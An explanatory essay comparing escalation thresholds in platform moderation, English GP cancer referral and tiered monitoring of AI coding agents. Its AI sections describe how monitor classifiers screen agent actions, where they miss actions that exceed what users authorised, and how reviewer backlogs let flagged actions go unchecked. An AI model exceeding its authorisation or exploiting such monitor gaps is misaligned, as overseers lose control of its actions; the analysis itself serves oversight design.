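# Escalation rules in content moderation and clinical referral, and what they show about tiered AI oversight

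## Tiered review in moderation, medicine and AI oversight

Tiered review is a way to check many cases with little expert attention. A first reviewer looks at every case, closes most of them, and passes the rest to a reviewer who is more expert, slower or more expensive. Social media platforms work this way when they look for posts that break their rules. So does the National Health Service in England, where a general practitioner (GP), the family doctor whom patients see first, decides who needs a hospital specialist. More recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have built a similar structure around AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. Software screens what the agent does, and only some of its actions reach a stronger model or a person.

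An escalation rule determines which cases are resolved at one tier, or level of review, and which go up to the next. Most rules set a threshold of risk or suspicion above which a case goes up. The threshold may be a score from a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), a combination of symptoms and age, or a count, such as three blocked actions in a row by an AI agent, after which its user is brought in.

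Review is tiered because there is too much material for experts to read it all. John Milton noticed this problem in the seventeenth century, when English law required a licence for every book. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, recalls Milton's complaint that a licenser had to be learned and judicious, and that anyone who was would find the work tedious. The problem is far worse on a large platform, where posts arrive faster than people can read them, a big enough staff would cost too much, and the material harms those who look at it all day. Bad cases are also rare, so an expert who read everything would spend nearly the whole day on harmless material.

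A drawback of tiered review, though, is that nobody more expert looks again at the cases the first tier closes unless someone complains, the patient comes back, or the organisation checks them.

### The basic measures

Four rates describe how an escalation rule performs, and a small table can define them. In this invented example, a first tier handles 10,000 cases, of which 100 are truly bad.

| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
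|---|---|---|---|
| Passed up | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Closed by the first tier | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually harmful or diseased, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of those cases that the rule escalates, 80 of 100, or 80%. Doctors call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the rule escalates, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. The conversion rate is the share of escalated cases that are actually harmful or diseased, 80 of 575, or about 14%. In medicine this is the positive predictive value.

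A rule that catches four bad cases in five and troubles only one harmless case in twenty sounds good, yet six of every seven cases it sends up are harmless. The base rate is responsible. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, and

conversion rate = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *d* and *f* stay the same, raising the base rate to 10% raises the conversion rate to 64%, while lowering the base rate to 0.1% reduces the conversion rate to below 2%. The rule distinguishes bad cases from harmless ones equally well in all three settings. A low conversion rate is therefore weak evidence of a bad rule, and comparing two organisations by conversion rate alone can be very misleading if one sees a higher proportion of bad cases.

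Once the next tier has reviewed the escalated cases, an organisation knows the 80 and the 495 in the table, and therefore its conversion rate, but not the 20 that were never escalated. To learn its detection rate, it has to examine cases that its rule excluded from review, which uses the attention the rule is meant to save.

Another difficulty is that someone has to establish what is "truly bad", and the three systems differ a good deal in how they do this.

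### How a platform's queue works

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified account of the moderation process. Ofcom put it together after two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. When a user uploads a post, automated systems compare it with databases of material already known to break the rules and block it if they find a match. Otherwise the post goes live, typically within seconds. If a classifier then flags it, or a user or outside organisation reports it, the post joins a queue for human moderators, who remove it if they find it breaks the rules. The person who posted it can usually appeal.

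Some services let a classifier remove posts by itself, commonly for spam. Others leave much of the work to volunteers. Few services have a person read everything before publication.

Human moderators usually see only posts that a classifier or a user has flagged, so a bad post that neither flags stays up. Ofcom concludes that services design moderation to limit how often people view rule-breaking content, and that the process cannot guarantee its absence. Even a post in the queue may stay visible while it waits for review. Taking queued posts down immediately would shorten exposure to bad posts but would also silence harmless ones, so the choice of what happens during the wait is part of the escalation rule.

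Moderators cannot clear the queue promptly, so its order matters nearly as much as the threshold for entering it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks posts for human review by severity (how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and the likelihood that it breaks the rules. Meta's account of this system dates from November 2024, before the company moved toward AI review. Before Meta adopted this ranking, reviewers spent most of their time on whatever users reported, much of which was minor or plainly within the rules.

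Meta does not publish a formula for combining the factors. If it multiplied them, a fast-spreading post with a one-in-five chance of being a serious threat would easily outrank a post that is almost certainly spam but that no one is sharing. That order seems right for reducing harm, but reviewers would spend more time on uncertain cases, so their conversion rate, the share of reviewed posts that turn out to be violations, would fall. A manager who judged the queue by that rate might try to reverse the decline. Ofcom notes that services must choose between sparing many people a mildly harmful post and sparing a few people a very harmful one, because a finite number of moderators cannot fully do both.

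Specialists in Meta's policies and in particular subjects work a tier above the general reviewers. Some posts go to them without passing through the ordinary queue. In a case the Oversight Board took up in 2024, a Meta system for early review of high-risk content flagged a video because it was likely to go viral. Policy experts removed it under a rule against exposing people at risk, a group that Meta says includes people accused of blasphemy in Pakistan. By then the video already had 48,000 views and more than 14,000 shares.

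### One post and 45 flags

Another Pakistani case shows every tier of review. On 16 May 2023 a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video of a speech that a politician had given in Pakistan's parliament the day before. The country was in turmoil after the arrest of the former prime minister, Imran Khan, a week earlier. The politician described what he called an ancient Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to hold back the Nile's floods, and proposed something similar for Pakistan's rulers. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), he said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". He counted himself among the guilty. Users shared the post about 20,000 times.

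The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) says that Meta's automated systems flagged the post as a possible violation 45 times between June and September 2023. Two of the resulting reports reached general reviewers. The first reviewer found no violation, but the second found that the post broke the policy on violence and incitement.

For most accounts, such a finding would usually lead to removal. But this outlet was in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives certain accounts an extra review before enforcement, so the post stayed up until policy and subject experts had reviewed it. They found no violation. Meta then referred the case to the Oversight Board, which it set up to give binding rulings on individual posts. The Board consulted specialists in the region's language and politics and sent Meta 18 written questions. In April 2024, when the post was almost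 eleven months old, the Board agreed that it should stay up.

Meta said that its higher-tier expert teams weigh context in more detail than reviewers working at scale, who find it hard to tell a credible threat from heated rhetoric. The experts considered the full speech, the neutral caption, the outlet's record, and its lack of any tie to the politician. In May 2023, Meta's internal guidance to reviewers also contained an exception, missing from the public policy, for threatening speech that someone shares to inform others, as a news report does. The Board relied on this exception and added that the speech was in any case figurative.

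The 45 flags are somewhat suspect as evidence of agreement because they came from one company's automated systems looking repeatedly at one post. The speech did contain a call for hangings, and a classifier that reacts to that once will probably react to it again. On the Board's reading, all 45 were false alarms. The disagreement between the two human reviewers was much more informative because it showed that trained people could differ on the post. A rule that sent every such split to an expert would have picked out this case without any special treatment for the account.

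This is a single case that Meta chose to refer because it was difficult, so it can't show how often general reviewers are wrong. It does show that in moderation, the highest tier's judgment determines what counts as "truly bad". No laboratory test could have settled whether the speech was incitement, so the reading of the highest tier, which had more time and better advice, became the correct answer.

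### Referral from a GP to a specialist

An English GP is also a first tier, though a highly trained one. Patients can go straight to an emergency department and a few other services, but they need a GP's referral for most planned specialist care. The great majority of coughs, headaches and stomach pains have no dangerous cause, and the GP deals with them at the practice. Instead of referring the rest, the GP can order tests, ask a specialist for written advice, or tell the patient to return if a symptom lasts or changes.

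That last option has no close equivalent on a platform. A patient whose case the GP has closed can reopen it by coming back, and the fact that the symptom has persisted is new information that helps the GP decide whether to refer. This works only if the patient understands what to watch for, can get another appointment, and has a disease that allows the delay.

When a GP refers a patient, the letter normally goes to a hospital department, where a clinician reads it and either decides how soon to see the patient or sends the letter back with advice. In some areas a single point of access receives referrals first and directs them. Most referrals join a routine queue. Suspected cancer has its own urgent route, with a national target for how quickly the patient should have a diagnosis or the all-clear. National guidance lists the findings that should prompt this route, usually a symptom or test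 result combined with the patient's age.

A GP can refer a patient urgently when the risk of cancer is above the threshold, even without believing that the patient has it. Most people referred this way turn out not to have cancer for the same reason as in the table above, because the disease is uncommon even among people with worrying symptoms. That is good news for patients, but the referrals are a heavy load for a hospital with a fixed number of scanners and endoscopists.

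Medicine has one large advantage over moderation as a source of evidence, because a biopsy usually settles whether a tumour is malignant, however senior the referring doctor was. England also registers cancer diagnoses however the patient arrived, including those found in an emergency department after a GP had seen the patient and not referred them. The blind row of the table can therefore be partly filled in, since missed cases tend to surface later, often at a worse stage. Analysts can then estimate what share of cancers the urgent route caught.

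### Oversight of AI agents in 2026

The newest of the three systems began with people doing nearly all the checking. A coding agent, which writes and runs software for a user, would stop before each risky command and wait for approval. Users grew tired of this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts; by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Some users switched the prompts off. The lowest tier of review relied on people, whose attention is scarce, to read every prompt, and they had more or less stopped reading them.

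In tiered AI oversight, monitors do the first review instead of a person. Monitors are classifiers or language models that score an AI system's actions or outputs for risk. A stronger or slower model examines what they flag, and people review the cases that remain.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's tiered review for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. When it wants to act outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Under the old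 arrangement, the user would have received all 720 requests.

That saves a great deal of attention, though the ratios will differ with the kind of work. The counts show the volume at each tier but don't measure safety. Judging the rule would require knowing how many of the 713 approved actions, or of the 9,280 that no one reviewed, the user would have wanted to stop.

Anthropic has published both the design of Claude Code's tiered review and rates for it. Fixed rules allow edits inside the user's own project and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. Everything else goes to a two-stage classifier. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons step by step about the same material before deciding. Neither stage sees the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot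 use them to win approval.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the two stages together had a rate of 0.4%. Adding the second stage also lowered the detection rate, from about 93% to 83% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and from 98% to 94% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

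Any chain of tiers will show some drop of this kind, because every tier must flag a bad case for it to be caught. The detection rates therefore multiply, and a second tier that sees only what the first escalates can't recover what the first missed. Here the second stage dismissed about 95% of the false alarms, but also about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first had caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on how disruptive an interruption is and how harmful a deleted database would be. The 83% figure is also uncertain, because it is based on only 52 actions. An employee had refused each of these or someone had flagged it afterward, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that everyone overlooked.

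In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier, such as a request to "clean up" some code, as permission for a drastic step. Meta's reviewers faced much the same problem with the parliament speech, where the alarming feature was obvious but the context was hard to judge.

Claude Code escalates to a human after a set number of blocks, returning to asking its user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic made this arrangement the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). To support the change, it cited an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier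 stopped 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the gap is probably smaller for developers doing real work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other agents refer decisions to a human based on the kind of action rather than a monitor's suspicion. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. The governance framework for AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond limits the user has set. In other arrangements, people watch an agent as it works and step in when they choose, or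 review its actions in batches afterward. Many developers also favour relaxing the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. In the table's terms, they would raise the threshold based on past results, and how safe that is depends on whether anyone has checked the cases in the blind row.

Content moderation and medical referral have used escalation rules long enough to show how those rules fail. People change their behaviour or paperwork to get the result they want. The mix of escalated cases changes over the years without anyone deciding it should. Reviewers come to accept automated recommendations. What can we learn from these failures about tiered AI oversight?

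The answer has to allow for three differences between AI oversight and the other two fields. An agent that is refused can try another route within seconds, so its cases are often linked, like one user's repeated uploads, rather than separate, like a succession of patients. The reviewer and the agent under review may be versions of the same model. Reviewers must also judge both fact (did the command delete the files?) and interpretation (had the user agreed to it?), so AI oversight falls between the biopsy and the parliament speech in how far facts can settle a case.

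## Choosing the threshold for escalation

A threshold for escalation trades unnecessary escalations against missed cases. If the first tier escalates a harmless case, an expert loses time on it, or a healthy patient spends two anxious weeks waiting for a scan. If it closes a serious case, nobody prevents the harm. Decision theory offers a simple rule for setting the threshold, provided that someone can say how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary escalation.

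### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is truly bad, given what the first reviewer can see. Let C_review be the cost of passing up a harmless case, and C_miss the cost of closing a bad one that the next tier would have caught. Passing a case up is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_review. Closing it is a mistake only if the case is bad, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

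p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_review,

which rearranges to

p > C_review / (C_review + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless review. At the threshold, escalating and not escalating are equally good choices. *Distinguishing variation in referral accuracy from referral threshold* (Burton, McLernon and Lee, 2017) defines a doctor's referral threshold the same way, as the probability of disease at which the doctor is indifferent between referring and not referring.

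The rule can also be used to infer C_miss / C_review from an existing threshold. In 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, lowered the cancer risk that should prompt an urgent referral from 5% to 3%. A 3% threshold makes sense if the ratio is 0.97 / 0.03, so that a miss counts about 32 times as much as a needless referral. The old threshold implied a ratio of 19. A "miss" here usually means a later diagnosis rather than a cancer that is never treated, because the patient can still reach hospital by another route.

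The rule can set the wrong threshold in practice for several reasons. If the next tier recognises only a share r of the bad cases it receives, escalation prevents less harm, and r × C_miss should replace C_miss in the formula. This barely changes the threshold at r = 0.9, but at r = 0.5 it nearly doubles a low threshold. The cost of a miss also varies from case to case. An agent that reads the wrong file does much less damage than one that deletes a live database, so a single threshold will be too low for the first or too high for the second. The formula also assumes that every review has the same cost, which stops being true when reviewers run out of hours.

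The cost rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose developers train a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, and it gives an action a score of 0.9. In the training data, that score meant nine harmful actions for every harmless one. If only one action in 5,000 is harmful in actual use, the same evidence means nine harmful actions for every 4,999 harmless ones, a probability of about 0.2%. A team that compared the raw score with the rule's threshold would overstate the risk by a factor of about 500.

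### Threshold and accuracy

A GP practice can catch more cancers than its neighbour because it has a lower threshold for referral, in which case it also sends more healthy patients to hospital. It can also catch more because it is more accurate at telling which patients are ill.

Burton and colleagues separated a practice's referral threshold from its skill at selecting patients. They used English data from 2010 to 2014 on 5,479 practices with at least 50 cancers each, about 1.08 million cancers in all. They plotted each practice's detection rate against its specificity, which is the share of patients without cancer whom the practice did not refer urgently, and fitted a curve through the points. A practice that lowers its threshold without getting better at selecting patients moves along the curve, finding more cancers and referring more people without cancer. A practice that selects better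 than average is above the curve.

Across English practices, the average detection rate was 47.4% and the average specificity 87.8%. On threshold, 36.8% of practices were statistical outliers, with 1,091 referring unusually readily and 928 unusually reluctantly. On accuracy, 22% were outliers, about equally split between unusually accurate and unusually inaccurate. Practices thus differed more in how much risk they would tolerate than in how well they picked patients. A reluctant practice can refer more patients, but one that picks the wrong patients needs a different remedy, and Burton et al. suggest reviewing individual cases, perhaps with colleagues.

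The detection rate comes directly from national records, but the specificity has to be estimated, because nobody records how many patients saw a GP with symptoms that might have meant cancer and did not have it. Earlier research had found that for many such symptoms, between 1% and 5% of patients turn out to have cancer. Burton and colleagues assumed 3%, a base rate unrelated to NICE's 3% threshold. With the same referrals, assuming 1% would have put the specificity at about 96%, and assuming 5% would have put it at about 79%. The 87.8% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate. Comparisons between practices are more reliable, because practices kept their relative positions when the researchers varied the assumption.

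The method bases each practice's assumed number of healthy patients on its number of cancers. A practice with many cancers therefore gets a large healthy group, which inflates its specificity. Burton and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the local cancer rate and thought experience might explain it, but some of the rise may result from this calculation.

Chance is the other difficulty. Murchie, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *General practice performance in referral for suspected cancer*, point out that an average practice sees only about 25 new cancers a year, and that some are much easier to recognise than others. Testicular cancer typically appears as a lump, whereas ovarian cancer tends to begin with vague symptoms. The researchers simulated practices whose true detection rates they knew, gave each a random set of cases, and checked whether the worst tenth still ranked in the bottom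 tenth. After 25 cancers, only 20% of them did, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. After 100 cancers, only 44% did.

Results from real practices were broadly consistent with the simulation. A practice's detection rate in one year only weakly predicted its rate in the next, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.26. Britain's health secretary had recently recommended publicly naming poor performers, but Murchie and colleagues concluded that nobody should publish single-year figures. Year-to-year variation affects the analysis by Burton and colleagues less, because they pooled five years of data and called a practice an outlier only if its whole 95% confidence region lay on one side of the line.

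### What extra referrals find

Burton and colleagues also modelled what would happen if practices with low urgent referral rates referred as often as those with high rates. They sorted practices into fifths by age-adjusted urgent referral rate and applied each fifth's average rates to 1,000 hypothetical cancers. The last column below shows the extra cancers per extra referral from each fifth to the next.

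| Practices by referral rate | Urgent referrals | Cancers found by urgent referral | Extra cancers per 100 extra referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2,976 | 428 | |
| Second | 3,897 | 463 | 3.8 |
| Middle | 4,424 | 481 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 5,013 | 488 | 1.2 |
| Highest fifth | 6,151 | 506 | 1.6 |

If every practice referred like the highest-referring fifth, urgent referral would find 164 more of the 5,000 cancers (3.3%), but referrals would rise by 8,294 (36.9%). These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the first is a share of all cancers and the second is growth in referrals. Urgent referral already found 2,366 of the cancers, so the number found would grow by 6.9%. That is still a small gain for so many more referrals, about 50 of which would be needless for each additional cancer found.

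Across all five groups, 10.5% of urgent referrals led to a cancer diagnosis, but only 2% of the extra referrals from a lower threshold would. The 10.5% average includes patients with obvious symptoms, whom every practice refers, while lowering the threshold adds only borderline patients. The cost rule applies to these borderline patients. By NICE's 3% standard, it would be worth raising the lowest fifth of practices to the referral rate of the middle fifth, but no further.

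The model may make low thresholds look slightly worse than they are, though. The highest-referring fifth contained 193 practices with unusually low accuracy and only 61 with unusually high accuracy, so a practice that copied this group would also pick up some of its poor selection. Selecting patients better could help more than lowering the threshold. *Concordance with urgent referral guidelines* used GP records of patients with any of six alarm features of cancer. Within a year, 9.9% of those whom GPs referred urgently were diagnosed with cancer, as were 3.6% of the 29,045 whom they did not. Some of those cancers may have been unrelated to the symptom. Among patients not referred urgently, the rate ranged from 2.8% for those with rectal bleeding to 9.5% for those with iron-deficiency anaemia. Referring more of the patients with anaemia looks a much better use of a hospital's time than asking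 practices to refer more patients of every kind.

### Referral rates and survival

The harm done by a missed referral depends on how much the patient would have gained from urgent referral, and counting the cancers found doesn't measure that gain. In *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality*, Møller, Gildea and colleagues (2015) followed 215,284 patients with cancers from 2009 and grouped them by how readily their GP practices used urgent referral. Compared with patients in the middle group, those whose practices were least ready to refer had a 7% higher hazard of death (the rate at which patients died during follow-up), and those whose practices were most ready had a 4% lower hazard. The researchers estimated that after four years 52% of patients in the least ready group had died, compared with 49% in the middle group and 47% in the most ready group.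 If the difference between the least ready and middle groups is causal, about 2,400 more patients in the least ready group might have been alive at that point had their GPs referred as readily as those in the middle group.

Round, Gildea and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Association between use of urgent suspected cancer referral and mortality*, with 1.4 million patients diagnosed between 2011 and 2015. Patients at the highest-referring fifth of practices had a 4% lower hazard of death than those at the lowest-referring fifth. Late-stage diagnoses were also slightly less common, and the researchers attributed between a third and a half of the reduction in mortality to earlier diagnosis.

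Neither team found that patients of practices with high conversion rates lived longer. In the larger study, after adjusting for cancer stage, patients of practices in the highest fifth for conversion rate had a 5% higher hazard of death than those in the lowest fifth. One possible reason is that some GPs refer only when they are nearly sure. A health service that rewarded practices for a high conversion rate could encourage GPs to wait in this way.

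These are observational studies, and practices that refer readily may differ in other ways that help their patients. Earlier diagnosis also lengthens measured survival, even if the patient dies on the same day, because survival is counted from diagnosis. A rough calculation suggests that urgent referral does not account for the whole difference. If about half of patients die within four years, a 4% lower hazard means roughly 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. But in the model by Burton and colleagues, going from the lowest fifth to the highest moves only 78 of every 1,000 cancers onto the urgent route. To explain the whole difference, urgent referral would have to prevent the deaths of nearly one in five of those 78 patients over the four years, which seems like a lot.

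One explanation more favourable to low thresholds is that a GP who refers readily may send the same patient at the first visit instead of the third. The cancer is counted once in the detection rate either way, so Burton and colleagues' model would not capture the benefit of earlier referral.

Both kinds of evidence support more referral by the practices that refer least, where extra referrals find the most cancer and patients fare worst. The two conflict for practices that already refer a lot, where extra referrals find little cancer, yet Møller and colleagues saw no sign that the survival advantage levelled off. Round and colleagues favour lower thresholds but warn of limited staff and of overdiagnosis, the discovery of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

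### A monitor on 100,000 actions a day

Harm is probably much rarer among an AI agent's actions than cancer is among patients with alarming symptoms, so lowering the threshold adds many more false alarms for each extra harmful action flagged. Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. At one threshold, the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, which comes to 18 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. At a lower threshold, the rates are 95% and 5%, and the monitor flags 19 harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones.

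Lowering the threshold would catch one more harmful action each day but add about 4,000 needless reviews, though on a chart of the monitor's performance, gaining five points of detection for four points of false alarms might look like a fair exchange. At five minutes each, those reviews would take some 333 hours, a full day's work for more than 40 people. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if preventing a single miss is worth more than all that work. That might be true for a leak of customer records, but it plainly isn't for a botched edit that the user can undo.

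In general, if lowering the threshold raises the detection rate by Δd and the false-alarm rate by Δf, and the base rate is b, the change is worth making when

C_miss / C_review > (Δf / Δd) × (1 − b) / b.

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.8 × 4,999, or about 4,000. Most of that comes from the base rate, which is usually the number people know least about. If 200 of the 100,000 actions were harmful instead of 20, a ratio of about 400 would be enough, but if only two were, it would have to be about 40,000. A team that takes over another company's threshold, or keeps its own after giving its agents a new kind of work, is assuming that the base rate and the costs are about the same.

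The same formula applies to the second stage of the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent, which dismisses most false alarms but also clears some harmful actions that the first stage flagged. At the rates Anthropic reported, if 20 of every 100,000 daily actions were harmful, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 needless blocks a day and let two more harmful actions through. It would be worth using unless a miss was worse than about 4,000 needless blocks. Whether this holds in practice depends on the actual share of harmful actions, which has to be measured in real use.

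A more accurate monitor would avoid much of this dilemma. With 95% detection and 1% false alarms, it would catch the nineteenth harmful action without the 4,000 extra reviews. Changing the existing monitor's threshold can't achieve this, just as referring every patient doesn't make a GP better at diagnosis.

### When OpenAI calls the police

The most public argument over a threshold in AI so far concerns a company's users rather than its agents. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for people who may use ChatGPT to plan violence. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. More serious cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

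In June 2025 this process flagged an account, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. More than seven months later, Global News reported, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that human reviewers had considered referring the account but had not found "credible and imminent planning". Since the lower tiers had brought the case to human reviewers, the dispute is about the threshold they applied at the last step.

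O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months before the letter, to cover users who pose a risk without discussing a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. Looser criteria lower the threshold, while expert advice ought to improve accuracy, and a rise in referrals could come from either change.

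Her letter is dated 26 February 2026, about two weeks after the shooting, so the criteria had apparently already changed when the shooting happened, but OpenAI did not refer the account until afterwards. When an organisation lowers a threshold, some cases it has already closed will meet the new one, but they will be missed unless someone reopens them. We cannot know whether a police visit would have prevented the killings, but by OpenAI's own account, reviewing old bans under the new criteria would have led to a referral.

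Solomon soon asked for something similar. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), he wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the police. The new criteria catch the one case everyone knows about, but this is weak evidence in their favour because any sufficiently low threshold would catch it. The reassessment would also show how many other people the same criteria would refer to the police, a figure that is still missing.

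Most of the pressure on OpenAI has been to escalate more readily. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that Canadian ministers had threatened legislation if the company did not act quickly. In September, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reported that the province was suing OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities. Other lawsuits allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the written criteria would matter less than who made the final decision.

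The law professor Michael Geist took the other side in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), which argued for more openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police. Under the cost rule, if failing to report a future killer is 1,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless person, the threshold is about 0.1%. Of every 1,000 people reported right at that threshold, 999 would have hurt no one, and few would call a risk of 0.1% "imminent and credible". Someone who finds that result intolerable can keep the rule and argue that a police visit over a private conversation does far more harm than the 1,000 to 1 ratio allows, or reject the rule and argue that the visit wrongs an innocent person in a way that no gain in other people's safety can justify.

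If OpenAI fails to report a user who goes on to kill someone, it faces lawsuits and anger from government ministers, while a needless report mainly harms the user. A company that considered only the harm to itself would therefore set the threshold too low and report too many users.

OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. One of the cases OpenAI cited as a success is in dispute. Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days over conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The company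 has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing how many cases its reviewers considered or how many referrals led to no action.

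## Matching escalations to reviewer capacity

The cost rule assumes that someone is free to review every escalated case. Suppose the organisation whose agents take 100,000 actions a day keeps its monitor at the higher threshold, where it flags 18 of the 20 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. It employs five reviewers, who each review 120 cases a day, or one every four minutes. Together they clear 600 of the roughly 1,000 cases flagged each day, so the backlog grows by about 400 a day. After 30 days, around 12,000 cases are waiting, which would take the reviewers 20 days to clear even if the monitor flagged nothing more.

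If the agents must stop until a reviewer approves each flagged action, their work stalls for weeks. If they carry on meanwhile, a reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival learns of a deleted database almost three weeks late. The reviewers could instead pick 600 of each day's flags at random and drop the rest, but then they would see only about 11 of the 18 harmful actions. The monitor would still have a detection rate of 90%, but the organisation would catch barely half of the harmful actions, even if its reviewers never made a mistake.

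With so few reviewers, a higher threshold could catch more harmful actions. Suppose the monitor then flagged 16 harmful actions and 580 harmless ones. Its detection rate would fall to 80%, but the reviewers would see all 16. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first would have much the same effect. Hiring more reviewers would too, but a team of nine could clear 1,080 cases a day, which would leave very little slack. Each day with two of them off sick would leave about 180 cases unreviewed, and the full team would need three days to catch up.

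*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents interact. Social media companies and the police have already had to work with queues too long for their staff to clear.

### The cross-check backlog

Meta's cross-check programme, which kept the Pakistani parliament speech online while experts considered it, had a backlog of this kind for a time. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal*, using documents from former employee Frances Haugen, reported that the programme exempted Meta's most influential users from normal moderation. Meta asked for outside advice, and the Oversight Board published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* in December 2022.

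Cross-check exists to prevent mistaken removals. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even at 99% accuracy it would have made a million mistakes a day. The programme had two queues. The first was for posts from a list of accounts. When a classifier or moderator found that one of these posts broke the rules, Meta left it up and sent it for further review. The second queue, added in 2021, was for posts from anyone. An algorithm selected them using factors including how likely the initial finding was to be wrong and how many people the post would reach.

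The list covered governments and officials, news organisations, celebrities, advertisers and other business partners, accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake, and accounts whose removal might cause legal trouble. A business could qualify because of the revenue it brought in. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to step in if it wrongly removed content. One employee could add an account without anyone else's approval. Meta had a team to make sure it enrolled every eligible government official, but no comparable system for journalists or human rights defenders. It would not show the Oversight Board the names on the list. About 42% of the posts reviewed through the list came from the United States and Canada, which had 9% of Facebook's monthly users.

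A post from a listed account could go through five reviews before Meta removed it. After the original finding, it could go to a regional team, then a central team with more discretion, then a wider group that included lawyers and communications staff, and occasionally the company's global leadership. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. Each extra tier was another chance to let a bad case through, as in Claude Code's two-stage classifier.

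Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that people mostly view posts soon after they are posted, so a rule-breaking post had usually reached most of its audience by the time anyone removed it.

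Meta also said that the posts that waited longest were of low severity, but the best-known case was more serious. The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and according to *The Guardian* they stayed online for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

The regional teams had to review posts by listed accounts first and gave ordinary users' posts whatever time was left. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and Meta enforced the original finding, usually by removing the post. When reviewers did reach these posts, they cleared about 80% of them in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. The posts that timed out may have included more real violations, since the algorithm moved likely mistakes up the queue, but many were probably harmless and were penalized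 because Meta had too few reviewers. The same shortage kept rule-breaking posts by famous people online.

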